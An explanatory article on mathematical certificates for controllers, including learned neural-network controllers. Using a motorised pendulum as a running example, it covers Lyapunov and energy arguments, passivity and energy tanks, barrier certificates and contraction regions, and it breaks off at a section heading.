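# Certificates for AI controllers: energy arguments, contraction regions, formal proofs and what they cover

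## What a certificate for a controller is

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system and sets what the system's motors, valves or brakes do next. Thermostats and airliner autopilots are controllers. A certificate for a controller is a mathematical object, such as a function or a proof. Once its properties have been checked, they imply a claim about the controlled system, for example that a robot arm comes to rest where it should or that a vehicle never exceeds a given speed.

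The idea dates from 1892, when the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that a system is stable if someone can find an energy-like quantity that never rises as the system moves. Interest in it has grown with learned controllers, which are usually neural networks and get their behaviour from training. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, list autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power system regulation as areas where the use of such controllers is growing. A learned controller can perform very well even if there is no formula that shows an engineer its limits.

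### State, motion and closed loop

The state of a system is the set of numbers that fully describe its condition at one instant. For a pendulum on a rigid rod, these are the angle a and the speed v at which the angle changes. The path the state traces over time is a motion, which many papers call a "trajectory". The target state is the state the system should end up in. An actuator turns a command into a physical effect, such as a motor at the pendulum's pivot. A disturbance is any influence that the controller did not command, such as a gust of wind or a knock.

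Control engineers write the law of motion as x' = f(x, u), where x is the state, x' is its rate of change over time and u is the command to the actuator. A controller is a rule π that gives a command for each state, u = π(x). Substituting this rule for u gives x' = f(x, π(x)), which depends only on the state. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of the field, calls the result the closed-loop system. The loop is closed because the physical system affects the controller through measurements and the controller affects the physical system through the actuator. Claims about stability or safety concern this closed loop. Attaching the same controller to a heavier pendulum makes a different closed loop, so a certificate for the original need not hold.

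One example serves throughout, a pendulum with a motor at its pivot:

a' = v

v' = −sin(a) + u, with the motor command u = −v

The angle is in radians and is zero when the pendulum hangs straight down. The units are chosen so that mass, length and gravity drop out of the equations. The term −sin(a) is the pull of gravity, and the command u = −v makes the motor push against the current movement, much as friction would. The target state is a = 0, v = 0, where the pendulum hangs still. The states under study form a box with angles from −π to π and speeds from −2 to 2, so the rod can start in any position with at most a moderate speed.

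Dawson and colleagues call the inverted pendulum, which a controller has to balance upright, the "classic toy example". The hanging pendulum is even easier, and its calculations are short enough to redo by hand.

### What testing leaves open

An engineer can test the pendulum's controller by starting it from many states and watching, but each run covers only one starting state, under one set of conditions, for the length of the run. The box contains infinitely many states, so tests can't cover them all. A grid of 1,000 angles by 1,000 speeds takes a million runs and leaves the states between the grid points untested. For a machine whose state has six numbers, a grid with 1,000 values of each takes 10<sup>18</sup> runs, which would last more than 30,000 years at a million runs a second. Neighbouring starting states often lead to similar motions, and an engineer may reasonably rely on that.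 But tests alone can't establish how similar the motions are, or for how long, and doing so takes a mathematical argument.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. However, the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing can prove a function correct if it has finitely many inputs, because a tester can try them all. The pendulum's angle and speed vary continuously, so a tester cannot try every combination.

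An engineer can see what a rule as simple as u = −v does between the tested points, but can't see this for a neural network. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor behaviour outside the training conditions and vulnerability to adversarial inputs among the well-known weaknesses of neural networks.

A controller's success rate can mislead when conditions differ from those in which it was measured. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards. The controller had a reported success rate of 90.11%, from trials on dry asphalt with a single initial condition. The new trials used a driving simulator and covered a grid of 1,152 combinations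 of weather, waiting time before the start, two switching thresholds, time of day and length of the run after the turn. In 215 trials the car turned to within 10 degrees of the required half-circle, and in 195 of those, or 16.9% of all trials, it was also steady enough at the end for normal driving to resume. The drop is slightly weaker evidence against the controller than it appears, because the two thresholds are part of the controller's own schedule, and changing them tested a controller set differently from the one that training produced. Even so, the original success rate did not predict the results across the rest of the grid, which is itself a finite set of tests with one run per combination.

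A long run of successes is also weak evidence that a controller is reliable if nobody has searched for failures. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a learned walking controller in simulation. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials of standard push tests, but a directed search within the same force limits made it fall every time.

### From motions to states

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes certificates as "mathematical witnesses" that reduce checking a property of whole motions to checking inequalities over states.

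Suppose a function W assigns a number to every state. Its rate of change along a motion is ∇W(x)·f(x, π(x)), the dot product of W's gradient and the system's velocity, which both depend only on the current state. To prove that W falls along every motion for as long as it stays inside the domain, it is therefore enough to show that this expression is negative at every state in the domain. The proof covers unlimited time without requiring anyone to solve the equations or simulate the system.

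The conclusion depends on two steps. The first is a theorem, proved once for all systems of the kind, that any function meeting certain conditions guarantees a certain property. The second is showing that this particular function meets those conditions for this particular closed loop. A mistake in either step leaves the claim without support. The conclusion also holds only for the equations and domain used in these steps, so a certificate for the pendulum on the box does not cover a pendulum that starts at speed 3 or a motor that sticks.

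Certification, unlike a certificate, is an authority's approval of a product, such as a type of aircraft. A certificate may be one piece of evidence in an application for approval, but a controller can have a flawless proof and no approval, and authorities have approved many controllers on other evidence. Chandra Shekar and colleagues make the same distinction for their driving trials, which they offer as evidence about a controller rather than as product certification. In research papers, "certified" nearly always has the mathematical sense. For example, the 2026 paper *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers* concerns guarantees about closed-loop behaviour and involves no regulator.

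### Finding and checking

A certificate may be hard to find, but it is usually much easier to check. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some patience, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, whether the factors came from a method, a lucky guess or an unreliable source.

Lyapunov functions are still hard to find. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, note that 130 years after Lyapunov's result, systematic derivations exist only for a few special cases. They trained a neural network of the type used for translation to read a system's equations and write out a candidate function. On randomly generated systems with non-polynomial equations, for which they knew of no algorithm, their best models found a valid function in 12.7% of cases. Even this low success rate can be useful, because each answer is an explicit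 formula that a separate program can test, so a wrong one wastes only computing time.

The check has to cover every state, so a certificate learned from samples can have the same problem as testing. Dawson and colleagues show how to train a network as the certificate. A program draws sample states, 10,000 of them in their pendulum example, and adjusts the network until the conditions hold at those samples. They warn that meeting the conditions at every sample gives only statistical evidence that the certificate is valid. MIT AeroAstro's *Certified Learning for Control*, a page by the group behind the survey, calls learned certificates "data-driven proofs", but that description is accurate only once someone has also checked the conditions between the samples.

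In Cao and colleagues' method, a language model proposes a certificate, and a quick test on sampled states rejects the obvious failures. Passing this test does not count as proof. Every condition then goes to a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that none exists, or to Lean, a proof assistant that accepts an argument only if each step follows by rule. In one case with two state variables, the model proposed both a control rule and a function meant to show that the system never enters an unsafe disc. Solvers proved three of the four required conditions. The fourth, that motion at the boundary of a safe circle always points inward, contained a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it timed out after 30 seconds. Lean rejected two attempted proofs of this condition and accepted the third. The method proved every condition for 81 of the 105 systems in the benchmark.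 Those 81 results depend on the solvers and Lean being sound and the problem being stated correctly, but not on the language model being reliable.

Checking a certificate is usually the easier part, but there are exceptions. Alfarano and colleagues gave their checking programs functions already known to be correct, and one solver failed to finish on 17.4% of them within ten minutes and on 5.9% within an hour. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) points out that even testing whether a polynomial of degree four ever goes below zero is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in all cases as the number of variables grows. This matters little with two variables, as in the pendulum, but it may make checking impossible for a robot with dozens.

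A failed search for a certificate proves very little. The system may be unstable, the right function may lie outside the family the program searched, or the program may have run out of time. Lack of a certificate is therefore no evidence that a controller is dangerous, but any claim that it is safe needs other support.

### Three kinds of evidence

An energy-monotone certificate is used to show that a system settles, or at least stays bounded. It relies on an energy-like quantity that never rises as the system moves, or rises no faster than energy comes in from outside. "Energy-monotone" is a descriptive label, not a standard term. Researchers use the term "Lyapunov function" when the quantity falls towards a target state, and "passivity" when they also count energy supplied from outside. A related type, the barrier certificate, marks off a set of safe states that the system cannot leave.

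A system is contracting if its different motions converge. A contraction metric is a way of measuring the distance between neighbouring motions under which that distance shrinks at a known rate. Contraction matters most for machines that have to follow a changing path, because they have no single resting point to settle at.

Energy and contraction are kinds of argument, each giving a different reason why a system's motions behave well. Formal proof is a standard of checking that an engineer can apply to either kind, and it requires checking the claim for every case in the stated domain. Textbooks contain many energy arguments that no machine has ever checked. A machine can also check claims that involve neither energy nor contraction, such as the claim that a controller's command never exceeds what the motor can deliver.

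For the pendulum, the three questions are whether it comes to rest at the bottom, whether two copies released from different angles end up moving together, and whether the check of either answer covered every angle and speed in the box.

Recent work often combines energy arguments, contraction and formal proofs. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) defines Lyapunov functions inside a proof assistant, so that software checks each line of the energy argument. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) pairs a contraction argument with a formal check. The program that Li and colleagues describe checks Lyapunov, barrier and contraction conditions, because each can be written as an inequality over a domain, and it returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A single machine could therefore have an energy certificate for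 coming to rest and a contraction metric for following a path, and the same verifier could check both.

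## Energy-monotone certificates

A pendulum with friction eventually hangs still because each swing uses up energy that nothing replaces. Lyapunov's method applies the same reasoning to any closed loop, even when the "energy" is a well-chosen formula with no physical meaning.

### Lyapunov's conditions

Let x' = f(x) be a closed loop that can rest at the target state x\*, and let D be a region around the target. A Lyapunov function is a smooth function V on D with two properties:

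V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state in D

V'(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 at every state in D

How much an engineer can conclude depends on how firmly V falls. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of course notes from MIT, gives three versions of the condition:

| Condition away from the target | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| V' ≤ 0 (never rises) | Stable: a motion that starts close enough to the target stays close |
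| V' < 0 (strictly falls) | Asymptotically stable: nearby motions also approach the target |
| V' ≤ −kV for some k > 0 | Exponentially stable: V shrinks at least as fast as e<sup>−kt</sup> |

The last row concerns the value of V, but an engineer usually wants to know the distance to the target. Dawson and colleagues therefore also require V to lie between two fixed multiples of the same power of that distance, so that a small V guarantees a small distance.

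Digital controllers act in steps, and many papers describe the closed loop by a rule g that gives the next state from the current one. V then has no rate of change to test, so the condition becomes V(g(x)) < V(x) at every state except the target. Li and colleagues give their verifier the condition in this form.

### Why a motion cannot leave a sublevel set

A sublevel set G consists of all states in D where V is at most some value c. If G is bounded and lies strictly inside D, then it is forward invariant, meaning that a motion starting in G never leaves it.

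To prove this, suppose a motion leaves G, and let t₁ be the last moment before it does. Just after t₁ the state is still in D, because G lies strictly inside D, so V' ≤ 0 holds. V therefore cannot rise above its value at t₁, which was at most c. But every state of D outside G has V above c, so the motion cannot have left.

In discrete time, the proof also requires every step from G to land in D. Otherwise, a step could go from G to outside D without passing through the states in between, and nothing is known about V where it lands.

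If V strictly falls in G, every motion that starts there settles at the target, so G is part of the region of attraction. Tedrake gives a one-variable example, x' = −x + x³, with V = x²/2. Then V' = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except zero. This certified region is the whole region of attraction, because a motion that starts beyond 1 or −1 runs off to infinity.

Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) point out in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* that a Lyapunov function alone proves only that some region of attraction exists, and the size of that region may be unknown. A guarantee for a particular set of starting states requires the whole set to fit inside a sublevel set on which the Lyapunov conditions hold.

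### The pendulum's energy

For the pendulum with u = −v, the natural candidate is the mechanical energy:

E = v²/2 + 1 − cos(a)

The term v²/2 is the energy of movement and 1 − cos(a) is the energy of height. Both are zero when the rod hangs still. Along a motion,

E' = v·v' + sin(a)·a' = v(−sin(a) − v) + v·sin(a) = −v²

The gravity terms cancel because gravity only converts height into speed and back, so the only term left is the energy that the motor removes. E never rises, but it doesn't strictly fall, since E' is zero whenever v is zero. This happens at the end of every swing, when the rod stops for an instant before turning back.

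Showing that the energy never rises (E' ≤ 0) is not enough to prove that the pendulum settles. With the motor off, E' is zero everywhere, so the condition holds, yet the pendulum swings forever. The proof must also distinguish a rod that pauses from one that has stopped.

LaSalle's invariance principle applies to a bounded sublevel set of V that motions cannot leave and on which V' ≤ 0. Every motion in that set approaches the largest invariant set where V' = 0, which consists of the states from which a motion can continue forever without V falling. This excludes states where V' = 0 only momentarily as a motion passes through.

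For the motorised pendulum, E' = 0 exactly when v = 0. At such a state v' = −sin(a), so the rod starts to move again at once unless sin(a) = 0, that is, unless it hangs straight down or stands exactly upright.

The upright position has energy 2. Around the hanging position, the states with E below 2 are those with

|v| < 2cos(a/2), for a between −π and π

This region is shaped like an eye, reaching speed 2 at the bottom of the swing and narrowing to a point at each upright position. Any starting state in it has energy c below 2. The states in the region with energy at most c form a bounded set, which the motion cannot leave. The hanging position is the only place in that set where the rod can stay, so by LaSalle's principle the pendulum settles there.

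### Where the energy argument stops

The argument fails at energy 2 because a rod placed exactly upright, with no speed, stays upright. A sublevel set that includes this state contains two rest states, and LaSalle's principle does not determine which one a motion approaches. Above energy 2, the rod may also go over the top and come to rest at angle 2π, which is physically the same hanging position but lies outside the box of states under study.

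Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call the boundary between two regions of attraction a "separatrix" and show that, in a system with one variable, the unstable rest points form this boundary. For the pendulum, the boundary consists of the upright position and the rare motions that coast to a stop there.

The energy proof guarantees that the pendulum settles from any state inside the eye, but it doesn't bound how long that takes. States near the upright position are inside the eye, and settling from them may take a long time. A small tilt away from upright grows roughly like e<sup>0.618t</sup>. A rod released at rest with a tilt of 0.001 radians needs about 12 units of time to fall by one radian, and making the tilt a thousand times smaller adds about 11 more.

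The eye is also smaller than the true region of attraction, so a state outside a certified region can still converge to the equilibrium. At angle 0.5 and speed 2, for example, the energy is 2.12, so this state is outside the eye. As the rod swings upwards, its speed changes at a rate of −1 − sin(a)/v per radian, so it loses at least one unit of speed per radian and stops before angle 2.5. Its energy is then below 1.81, and the proof applies from that moment.

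The proof holds despite some errors in the model but not others. Tedrake uses the term "common Lyapunov function" for a single function that falls for every value of an uncertain quantity. If the motor brakes more weakly or strongly than intended, so that u = −bv for some positive b, then E' = −bv² and the proof still works. But if the true gravity term is 1.1·sin(a), E' becomes −v² − 0.1·v·sin(a), which is positive for some slow motions. The real pendulum still settles, although proving it requires an energy formula with the right gravity constant.

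Replacing the continuous equations with discrete steps can also break the proof. Suppose a simulator advances the pendulum by adding 0.1 times the current rates to the angle and speed. If the rod starts horizontal and at rest, the first step leaves the angle unchanged but changes the speed to −0.1, which raises the energy by 0.005. The real pendulum gains no energy, so the stepping rule causes the entire increase. A verifier that receives the stepped equations would still be right to reject E.

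### The stricter condition that verifiers test

Programs that check Lyapunov functions usually test the stricter condition V' ≤ −kV or its discrete equivalent. The pendulum's energy fails this condition for every positive k. At angle 1 and speed 0, E is 0.46 and E' is 0, so the condition would require 0 ≤ −0.46k. The same failure occurs at every state where the rod pauses away from the bottom, including states arbitrarily close to the target. Such a program would return "falsified" even though the pendulum settles.

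Verifiers use the stricter test because of what happens near the target. There V and its rate of change both approach zero, and a program that works with approximate bounds cannot tell a tiny negative number from zero. Li and colleagues' example allows a tolerance of one millionth and checks, on a box of states from −2 to 2 in each variable, that

V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 0.000001

Without the term 0.1·V(x), the check would allow V to rise by almost a millionth at every step. The term makes the check require V to fall whenever it is above 0.00001. For motions that stay in the box, the check therefore proves that V eventually drops to about 0.00001, but it does not cover what happens closer to the target.

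An engineer can repair the pendulum's energy by adding a term that keeps falling while the rod pauses:

W = E + ½·v·sin(a)

Writing s for sin(a) and c for cos(a), the rate of change is W' = −(1 − c/2)v² − ½vs − ½s². At angle 1 and speed 0 this is −0.35, where E' was zero. For angles between −π/2 and π/2, W is positive except at the target, and

−W' − 0.4W = (0.8 − c/2)v² + 0.3vs + (0.5 − 0.4/(1 + c))s²

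The coefficient of v² is at least 0.3 and the coefficient of s² is at least 0.1, so four times their product is at least 0.12. This is more than 0.09, the square of the middle coefficient, so the expression is never negative. Therefore W' ≤ −0.4W at all of these angles and at any speed.

W bounds how long the rod takes to get close to rest, since it falls at least as fast as e<sup>−0.4t</sup>, but it covers fewer starting states. The largest sublevel set that stays within these angles has W below 0.875. This set includes a rod released from rest at angles up to about 83 degrees, whereas the argument with E and LaSalle's principle covers a release from rest at any angle short of upright. A different function could pass the stricter test on a larger region, but none could pass it on the whole box, because the box contains the upright position. A rod at rest there stays at rest, so V' is zero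 while V is positive.

### Passivity

So far nothing outside the closed loop has acted on the pendulum. Now let someone push it with a turning force w, so that v' = −sin(a) − v + w. The energy then changes at the rate

E' = vw − v²

The product vw is the power that the push supplies. The pendulum's energy can rise, but no faster than the push supplies it, and control engineers call a system with this property passive. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, define passivity over a whole period. For stored energy V, input u and output y, the inequality

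V(x(t)) − V(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ y(s)·u(s) ds

has to hold for every possible input. For the pushed pendulum, the input is w and the output is v.

Passivity is useful for robots that touch things. If two passive systems exchange energy without creating any, their total energy cannot rise on its own. A passive robot arm can therefore press against a door or a table without building up ever larger oscillations, and the engineer doesn't need a model of either object. Califano and colleagues use the term "passivity as must" for the view that a robot must be passive towards its surroundings. The argument for this view is that for any robot that isn't passive, there is a passive object that would make the pair unstable.

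The argument against passivity is that it can be too cautious. The destabilising object may never occur in practice, and a controller designed for every possible object may do its actual job badly. Califano and colleagues also note that some tasks, such as walking, need a continual supply of energy, which a purely passive design cannot provide.

### Energy tanks

A learned controller comes with no guarantee of passivity, but an energy tank adds one from outside the controller. The tank is a number T in the robot's software that starts at a chosen value and decreases by the energy the motors put into the machine. If T reaches a set minimum, the software replaces the motor command with zero.

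Suppose a neural network chooses the pendulum's motor command u freely, with no built-in braking. The rod's energy changes at the rate uv + wv and the tank's at −uv, so their sum changes at the rate wv, the power from outside. This rate does not depend on u, so the rod and tank together are passive whatever the network does.

The budget also limits the motion. If the rod starts at rest at the bottom with 1.5 units in the tank, and nobody pushes it, its energy can never exceed 1.5. It cannot swing beyond 120 degrees or move faster than 1.73, so no policy can bring it upright.

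*Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (Zanella, Palli and colleagues, 2023) shows how to track the tank's energy, T, in a digital controller. If the motor force is constant during each time step, the energy spent in the step is exactly that force times the change in position, however long the step is. The paper's controller also never refills the tank when the machine drives the motor backwards, so T can only go down.

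The usefulness of the guarantee depends largely on the tank's starting budget. A tank with a very large budget satisfies the definition of passivity but hardly restricts the robot. Zanella, Palli and colleagues therefore run the learned policy many times without a tank, record the most energy it uses, and fill the tank with slightly more than that. An empty tank is then also a sign that the task is not going as expected. They tested this on a simulated robot arm opening a door, first measuring the energy needed in 100 undisturbed runs and then adding an outside force. Without the tank the policy kept using energy, while the tank capped the total.

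They also trained policies to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum. A policy trained with an energy tank learned more slowly but ended with about the same score as one trained without it. At times during training, the policy without the tank used almost 50 times as much energy.

A budget limits how much energy the robot uses in total, but not how quickly. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak et al., 2025) adds a limit on the energy flow. In its simulations, an arm finds its way through a maze by touch. A policy trained without energy limits succeeded in every test that ignored energy use. When passing also required staying within a budget of 6 joules and a flow limit of 0.5 watts, the same policy consistently broke the flow limit. On a real arm, policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all three runs per setting, while the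 unconstrained one failed one run in three by pressing too hard. Three runs are too few to compare failure rates.

When the tank is empty, setting the command to zero stops the motor from adding energy, but it also stops the motor from braking. The pendulum would then keep swinging indefinitely, and an arm holding up a weight could drop it.

### A robot experiment with a metered policy

*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) tested an energy tank on a real arm that pushes a connector into its socket. The learned part is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It suggests how the arm should respond to contact by choosing the mass, damping and stiffness of an imaginary spring system that the arm imitates. It does not control the motors directly.

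These choices can inject energy. If the imaginary spring is already compressed by a distance x, raising its stiffness by K adds ½Kx² of stored energy. A separate program, the shield, checks each suggestion 250 times a second. It first limits the values to fixed ranges and requires enough damping for any increase in mass. It then withdraws from the tank 1.2 times the largest amount of energy that the change could add. If the tank holds too little energy for the full change, the shield applies only the fraction that the tank can supply.

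Cao, Li and You prove that, at each step, the stored energy and the energy in the tank together rise by no more than the energy supplied through contact, plus a numerical error. The proof assumes that the arm's displacement and speed stay within set bounds, but it holds wherever the suggestions come from.

In 1,000 samples of deliberately bad suggestions, the full shield never broke the damping rule, while a version without the projection step broke it in 50.5% of cases. The full shield's result is mainly a check of the software, because the shield enforces that rule by construction.

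The physical experiment had 90 trials, 30 for each of three controllers, with the same socket and the same force limits:

| Controller | Made contact correctly | Inserted the connector |
|---|---|---|
| Learned suggestions with shield | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Energy tank baseline | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Shield without the learned suggestions | 16 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The learned controller was also more accurate, with an average sideways error of 0.18 millimetres, compared with about 0.62 for the other two. No trial crossed a force limit. These results are good evidence that a learned policy can do delicate work within a metered energy budget, but weaker evidence that metering makes the arm safer, because all three controllers had protection in all 90 trials.

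### Bounded energy can still injure

Cao, Li and You acknowledge in the same paper that passivity limits the exchange of energy but not the peak force. In their simulations, the shielded policy had no passivity violations in 192 connector trials, but only 95.3% of the trials stayed within all the safety limits. The remaining nine or so must have exceeded a limit on force or torque.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how energy turns into force when a robot hits a person. They model the robot and the body part as masses M and m, with the skin and flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. If the robot arrives at speed v₀, the energy stored in the flesh at the moment of greatest compression, and the force at that moment, are

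U = ½·Mm/(M + m)·v₀² and F = √(2kU)

For a robot mass of 3 kilograms, a body part of 1 kilogram and a speed of 1 metre per second, U is 0.375 joules. If the body part's stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is 87 newtons. On a body part four times as stiff, the same energy produces 173 newtons. The pressure also depends on the contact area. A force of 87 newtons spread over a square centimetre is a firm press, but on a square millimetre, as at the corner of a sharp tool, the pressure is 100 times higher.

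A single energy limit cannot suit every tool and every part of the body. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) uses different limits for blunt, wedge-shaped, edged and sheet-like tools, and for different body parts. Its tests measured the contact force five times for each pairing of a tool shape with the hand, lower arm, upper arm, chest or face, and the forces stayed within the limits.

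Energy tanks are less effective against trapping, because power is force times speed. An arm that pins a hand against a table without moving draws no energy from the tank, however hard it presses. Robots near people therefore need separate force limits. The shield of Cao, Li and You has both a tank and a force limit, which stops the arm when the sideways force reaches 25 newtons.

### Barrier certificates

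A barrier certificate concerns safety alone, whether or not the system ever settles. It is a function h that is positive or zero at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and that satisfies

h' ≥ −αh

at every safe state, for some positive number α. (Some papers, including the survey by Dawson and colleagues, use the opposite sign.) Deep inside the safe set, where h is large, the condition allows h to fall. As the motion nears the edge, the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at the edge itself, where h = 0, h may not fall at all. A motion that starts with positive h keeps h at or above h(0)e<sup>−αt</sup>, which never reaches zero. A larger α lets the system approach the edge faster.

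In discrete time, the corresponding requirement is that every step from the safe side of the barrier also lands on the safe side. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses conditions of this kind. The "monotonicity" in the title refers to the order between states, not to energy. If one state is at least as large as another in every variable, it remains so after each step.

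Every Lyapunov function provides barriers, because motions cannot leave its sublevel sets. For the pendulum, h = 2 − E has h' = v², which is never negative, so a motion that starts in the eye-shaped region around the hanging position cannot leave it. Stability and safety are still different properties, and the pendulum can have either without the other.

The pendulum can be stable but unsafe. The rod overshoots the bottom before settling. For small swings, the overshoot is about 16% of the release angle. If the rod is released from rest at 0.5 radians, it swings to about −0.08 radians on the other side, so it would hit a glass standing at −0.05 radians before it settled.

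It can also be safe but not stable. With the motor off, a pendulum that starts with energy below 1 keeps that energy constant. It therefore keeps swinging but never passes the horizontal, and h = 1 − E satisfies the barrier condition with h' = 0.

A machine that has to reach a target and avoid obstacles needs proof of both. Edwards and colleagues prove these with two separate functions, one for settling and one for avoidance, which they find easier to construct than a single function for both. The stability condition (for settling) and the barrier condition (for avoidance) can conflict when a controller has to satisfy both while choosing its commands. Dawson and colleagues describe controllers that always enforce the barrier condition and relax the stability condition when necessary. The machine can then get stuck in front of an obstacle if no safe movement brings it closer to the target.

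### Barriers and the limits of the motor

The barrier condition above applies to an existing controller, while a control barrier function is used to design a new one. At every safe state, at least one available command u must give h' ≥ −αh. A controller can then choose such a command, or a filter can correct another controller's command when it would break the condition.

The word "available" is essential. Suppose the pendulum must not swing forwards faster than speed 1, and take h = 1 − v. Since v' = −sin(a) + u, the barrier condition becomes

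u ≤ sin(a) + α(1 − v)

If the motor can deliver any command, some u always satisfies this, and h looks like a valid control barrier function. Now suppose the motor can deliver at most 0.5 in either direction, and the rod is horizontal (a = −π/2) and falling towards the bottom at speed 1. Gravity accelerates it at rate 1, so the condition requires u ≤ −1. The motor can deliver only −0.5, so the rod speeds up past the limit even though the algebra was correct.

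Alavi and colleagues' definitions also help distinguish commands from disturbances. A safety proof has to show that at least one permitted sequence of commands keeps the system safe, but it has to cover every permitted sequence of disturbances, because nobody can choose disturbances such as wind. In both cases, the permitted range is part of the claim.

The energy argument is much less sensitive to a weak motor. The pendulum's energy is constant when the motor is off, and a command u changes it at the rate uv, where v is the velocity. This rate is negative whenever the command opposes the movement. If the software commands −v but the motor's output is limited to a magnitude of 0.5, the pendulum loses energy more slowly but still settles from every state in the eye.

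An engineer can use this to build a speed barrier that keeps the command within the motor's limit. One choice is h = ½ − E around the hanging position, with the command u = −v/2. Where h ≥ 0, the speed is at most 1, so the command is at most 0.5. The barrier condition holds because h' = v²/2 is never negative. This safe set is smaller than the one with h = 1 − v, and it includes a rod released from rest only if the release angle is at most 60 degrees from hanging. The set could be larger, since a rod released from the horizontal under constant braking at 0.5 reaches a top speed of only about 0.83. Proving a larger set safe would take a function that accounts for how much braking the motor can still do before the rod reaches the bottom.

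## Contraction regions

Energy functions and barriers refer to something fixed in advance, such as a target state or the edge of a safe set. For a robot arm that follows a new path every few seconds, an engineer would need a new energy function for each path. Contraction theory avoids this by comparing motions with each other. If all motions of a closed loop converge to one another, the engineer only has to make sure the desired motion is one of them.

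Control engineers usually trace the method to "On Contraction Analysis for Non-linear Systems", a 1998 paper by Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine, though mathematicians had published closely related results in the 1950s.

### The condition on neighbouring motions

Take two motions of x' = f(x) that are a tiny displacement δ apart. While δ stays tiny, it changes at the rate

δ' = A(x)δ

where A is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Its entries give the effect of a small change in each state variable on each rate of change.

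The contraction metric is a symmetric matrix M, possibly different at each state, that gives the displacement a squared length of δ<sup>T</sup>Mδ. It must be positive definite, which means that every displacement other than zero has a positive length. By the product rule, the squared length changes at the rate

δ<sup>T</sup>(M' + A<sup>T</sup>M + MA)δ

For the gap to close at some rate λ > 0, this must be at most −2λ times the squared length, whatever the direction of δ. That is the case exactly when

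M' + A<sup>T</sup>M + MA + 2λM is negative semidefinite,

meaning that the expression δ<sup>T</sup>(…)δ is never positive. The terms A<sup>T</sup>M + MA give the rate at which the motion stretches or squeezes the gap. M' accounts for the change in the measure itself as the motion passes from state to state, and it vanishes if M is constant. The last term, 2λM, sets the required speed. If the condition holds along a motion, the length of δ shrinks at least as fast as e<sup>−λt</sup>.

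A contraction region is a set of states in which the condition holds for one metric M and one rate λ, with the eigenvalues of M staying between two fixed positive numbers, p and q. *Contraction Analysis and Control of Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (Mao, Dong and Chen, 2026) explains that without these bounds, the distance between two trajectories could appear to shrink only because the metric was shrinking toward zero. The bounds also guarantee that the ordinary distance between trajectories is at most √(q/p)·e<sup>−λt</sup> times its initial value. The factor √(q/p) is the overshoot, which limits how much that distance can grow before it shrinks.

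### The pendulum's contraction region

For the pendulum with u = −v, the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (−cos(a), −1). Ordinary distance, with M equal to the identity matrix, does not work as a contraction metric because the distance between two rods with the same speed but different angles is momentarily constant. Similarly, the energy E stops falling whenever the rod pauses.

A constant metric that links angle and speed solves this:

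M = [[1, ½], [½, 1]]

The metric gives a displacement with angle part α and speed part β the squared length α² + αβ + β². Near the bottom of the swing, this is twice the repaired energy function W if the displacement is measured from the target. The cross term αβ serves the same purpose as the one in W.

Writing c for cos(a), the matrix to check is

A<sup>T</sup>M + MA + 2λM = [[−c + 2λ, ½ − c + λ], [½ − c + λ, −1 + 2λ]]

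A symmetric two-by-two matrix is negative semidefinite when neither diagonal entry is positive and the determinant is not negative. Here this reduces to

λ ≤ ½ − (1 − cos(a))/√3

The gap therefore closes at rate ½ at the bottom. The guaranteed rate falls to zero about 82 degrees either side of hanging, where cos(a) = 1 − √3/2, and is positive between these angles. The Jacobian does not depend on speed, so the region is a strip that includes every speed.

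### Keeping motions inside the strip

The strip is not forward invariant. A rod at 80 degrees moving outwards at speed 1 passes 82 degrees almost immediately, and this metric gives no guarantee beyond that angle.

No motion leaves the set of states where the energy E = v²/2 + 1 − cos(a) is below √3/2, about 0.866, because E never rises. In this set 1 − cos(a) is also below √3/2, so the set lies inside the strip. The part of the set around the hanging position is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its states stays inside it, because 1 − cos(a) curves upwards within 90 degrees of hanging.

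Two copies of the pendulum that start in this set therefore converge, and the higher of their energies determines the guaranteed rate. Suppose one rod starts at rest at 60 degrees and the other at −30 degrees. Both have energy of at most 0.5, so the gap closes at a rate of at least 0.21. After 10 units of time the angles differ by at most 13 degrees, compared with 90 at the start. The true difference is much smaller, since both rods soon swing near the bottom, where the rate is close to ½.

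For this undisturbed pendulum, contraction adds little to the energy argument, which already proves that both rods come to rest at the bottom.

### Why two motions need a path between them

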